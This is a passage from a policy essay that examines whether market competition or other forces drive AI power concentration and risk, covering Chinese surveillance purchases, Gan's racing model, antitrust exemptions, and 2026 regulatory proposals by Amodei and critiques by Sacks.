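Governments may also want AI so they can control their own citizens. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of unrest in China with public authorities' purchases and found that authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. To check whether the technology curbed protests, they looked at weather that usually encouraged people to protest. It had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

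The companies that won these contracts later developed more software for both private customers and the government. An earlier study by Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman suggests this was partly because government contracts could give companies access to surveillance data that also helped them build commercial products. The purchases followed unrest rather than pressure from a competitor, so this is good evidence that political demand can drive AI development. Competition between suppliers may still have made the cameras cheaper or better. The findings also come from one autocracy and one kind of AI, and a court in another country might have stopped the purchases.

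Laws affect how long a company's lead lasts. A patent, for example, is a temporary monopoly that a government grants. Vincent and colleagues argue that American courts greatly relaxed competition law in the internet era, letting the developers of new technology own critical communications networks. They cite a 2004 Supreme Court case in which Justice Scalia warned that heavy antitrust intervention could discourage companies from investing in such networks. If a change in the law could have prevented an AI company from becoming dominant, blaming competition alone would be misleading.

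Comparing countries with the same AI but different laws would help to separate these causes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. A comparison with the United States will be imperfect, because many of the same companies sell AI in both places.

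Some leaders want power whether or not a rival threatens them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, and competition with Google didn't require that arrangement. Motives are hard to test, though, because leaders who want power for its own sake can say that competitors left them no choice.

The cost of AI would favour large organisations under any economic system. Very few laboratories can afford a large particle accelerator, though they don't compete for customers. But high costs can limit the number of machines without putting them under one person's control. CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the largest accelerator, belongs to more than 20 countries, each with a vote.

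Developers spend more on training partly because their rivals do, so a cost that shuts out newcomers may result from market pressure. When cost and market pressure reinforce each other, there may be no single answer to how much each contributes to the concentration of power.

Gan's model has the same difficulty. Its companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each ignores the harm its own speed could do to the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already take full account of the danger their own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. Both figures are correct, so the share of AI's dangers, or of its effect on power, that can be blamed on market pressure depends on which other causes have already been removed.

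### Breaking up companies or slowing them down

People who think there is too little competition want governments to block mergers, break up dominant companies and support open models. But more developers may mean a faster race, and open models can spread dangerous abilities. People who think racing is the problem want developers to agree to limit the pace of development, which requires competitors to coordinate, as cartels do.

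This conflict became public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace. A few days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to exempt AI companies from competition law.

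David Sacks, who advises President Trump and was the White House's AI chief until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. According to Constantin, Sacks accused them of pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed replacing product liability with an approval process for AI. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline companies.

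A company that slows down alone may not achieve much. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its research to the level that a rule for all three would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a company that can convincingly commit to caution, because they expect its rivals to slow down too. But rivals are unlikely to believe a promise that outsiders can't check.

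An agreement among all the companies would do more, but each could gain by secretly breaking it. Gan suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. American authorities already judge some joint ventures and technical standards by weighing their effects. Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to train their models could also discuss what to charge for them.

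The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, avoids part of this problem because it covers safety controls and audits rather than speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race. Even if every company in the model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the companies would race harder.

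In October, Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, because it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. His objection is fair for any fixed threshold. Suppose a training run of that size costs £70 million today. If chip performance for the same money keeps improving by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023, the run will cost less than £10 million in five years. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly.

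Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that he wants compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. The government might also be able to block a model's training or release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cool reception outside Anthropic.

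Rules like these could protect the leading companies even if those companies had good motives. Suppose audits cost £20 million a year. A company with £20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with £20 million would spend all of its revenue. Exempting small developers would solve that problem. Protecting the leader's position is harder to avoid. If one company is six months ahead of a rival and both must wait 90 days at the same stage, it will still be six months ahead afterwards.

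Karpf points out that Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping its lead. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he named AI companies as a risk, after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and could influence their many users.

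Asking for regulation doesn't reveal much about a company's motives. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could fear a catastrophe and also like a rule that kept newcomers out. It is more useful to ask who would write the rule, whom it would cover and whether smaller developers could still catch up.

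In theory, open research might ease both fears. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Today's open-weight models fall well short of this because they lag behind the leading private models and usually don't reveal all of the developer's methods. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and criminals who might use what the companies published.

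### Bargaining over data and public AI

Some remedies don't fit either diagnosis. The collective bargaining that Vincent and colleagues propose would reduce competition among journalists, researchers and other producers of information to give them more power over AI companies. The producers could demand payment, limits on how AI companies use the data, and regular reports on that use.

The proposal depends less on new AI regulation, which Vincent and colleagues think AI companies have the political influence to resist. But producers would need to stop AI companies from getting the same information elsewhere, and the companies already have a lot of it. A high fixed fee, like a fixed audit cost, would also be hardest on newcomers, though producers could charge a percentage of revenue instead.

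Governments could also build AI themselves. The Chicago researchers find that a public project that put safety before speed could make the race safer, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious. According to UChicago News, Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. Such a project would add a developer that was not determined to win the race, while giving antitrust advocates the additional competitor they want.

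The AI Now Institute doubts that public spending on "public-interest AI" would benefit the public as much as it would benefit technology companies. A government that rented all its computing power from Microsoft or Amazon would become another large customer of theirs and still depend on them. Owning the computers would reduce that dependence but give the government more control over AI, including AI it might use against its critics. Several countries could instead own a project jointly, as they do with CERN, so that no government could direct it alone.
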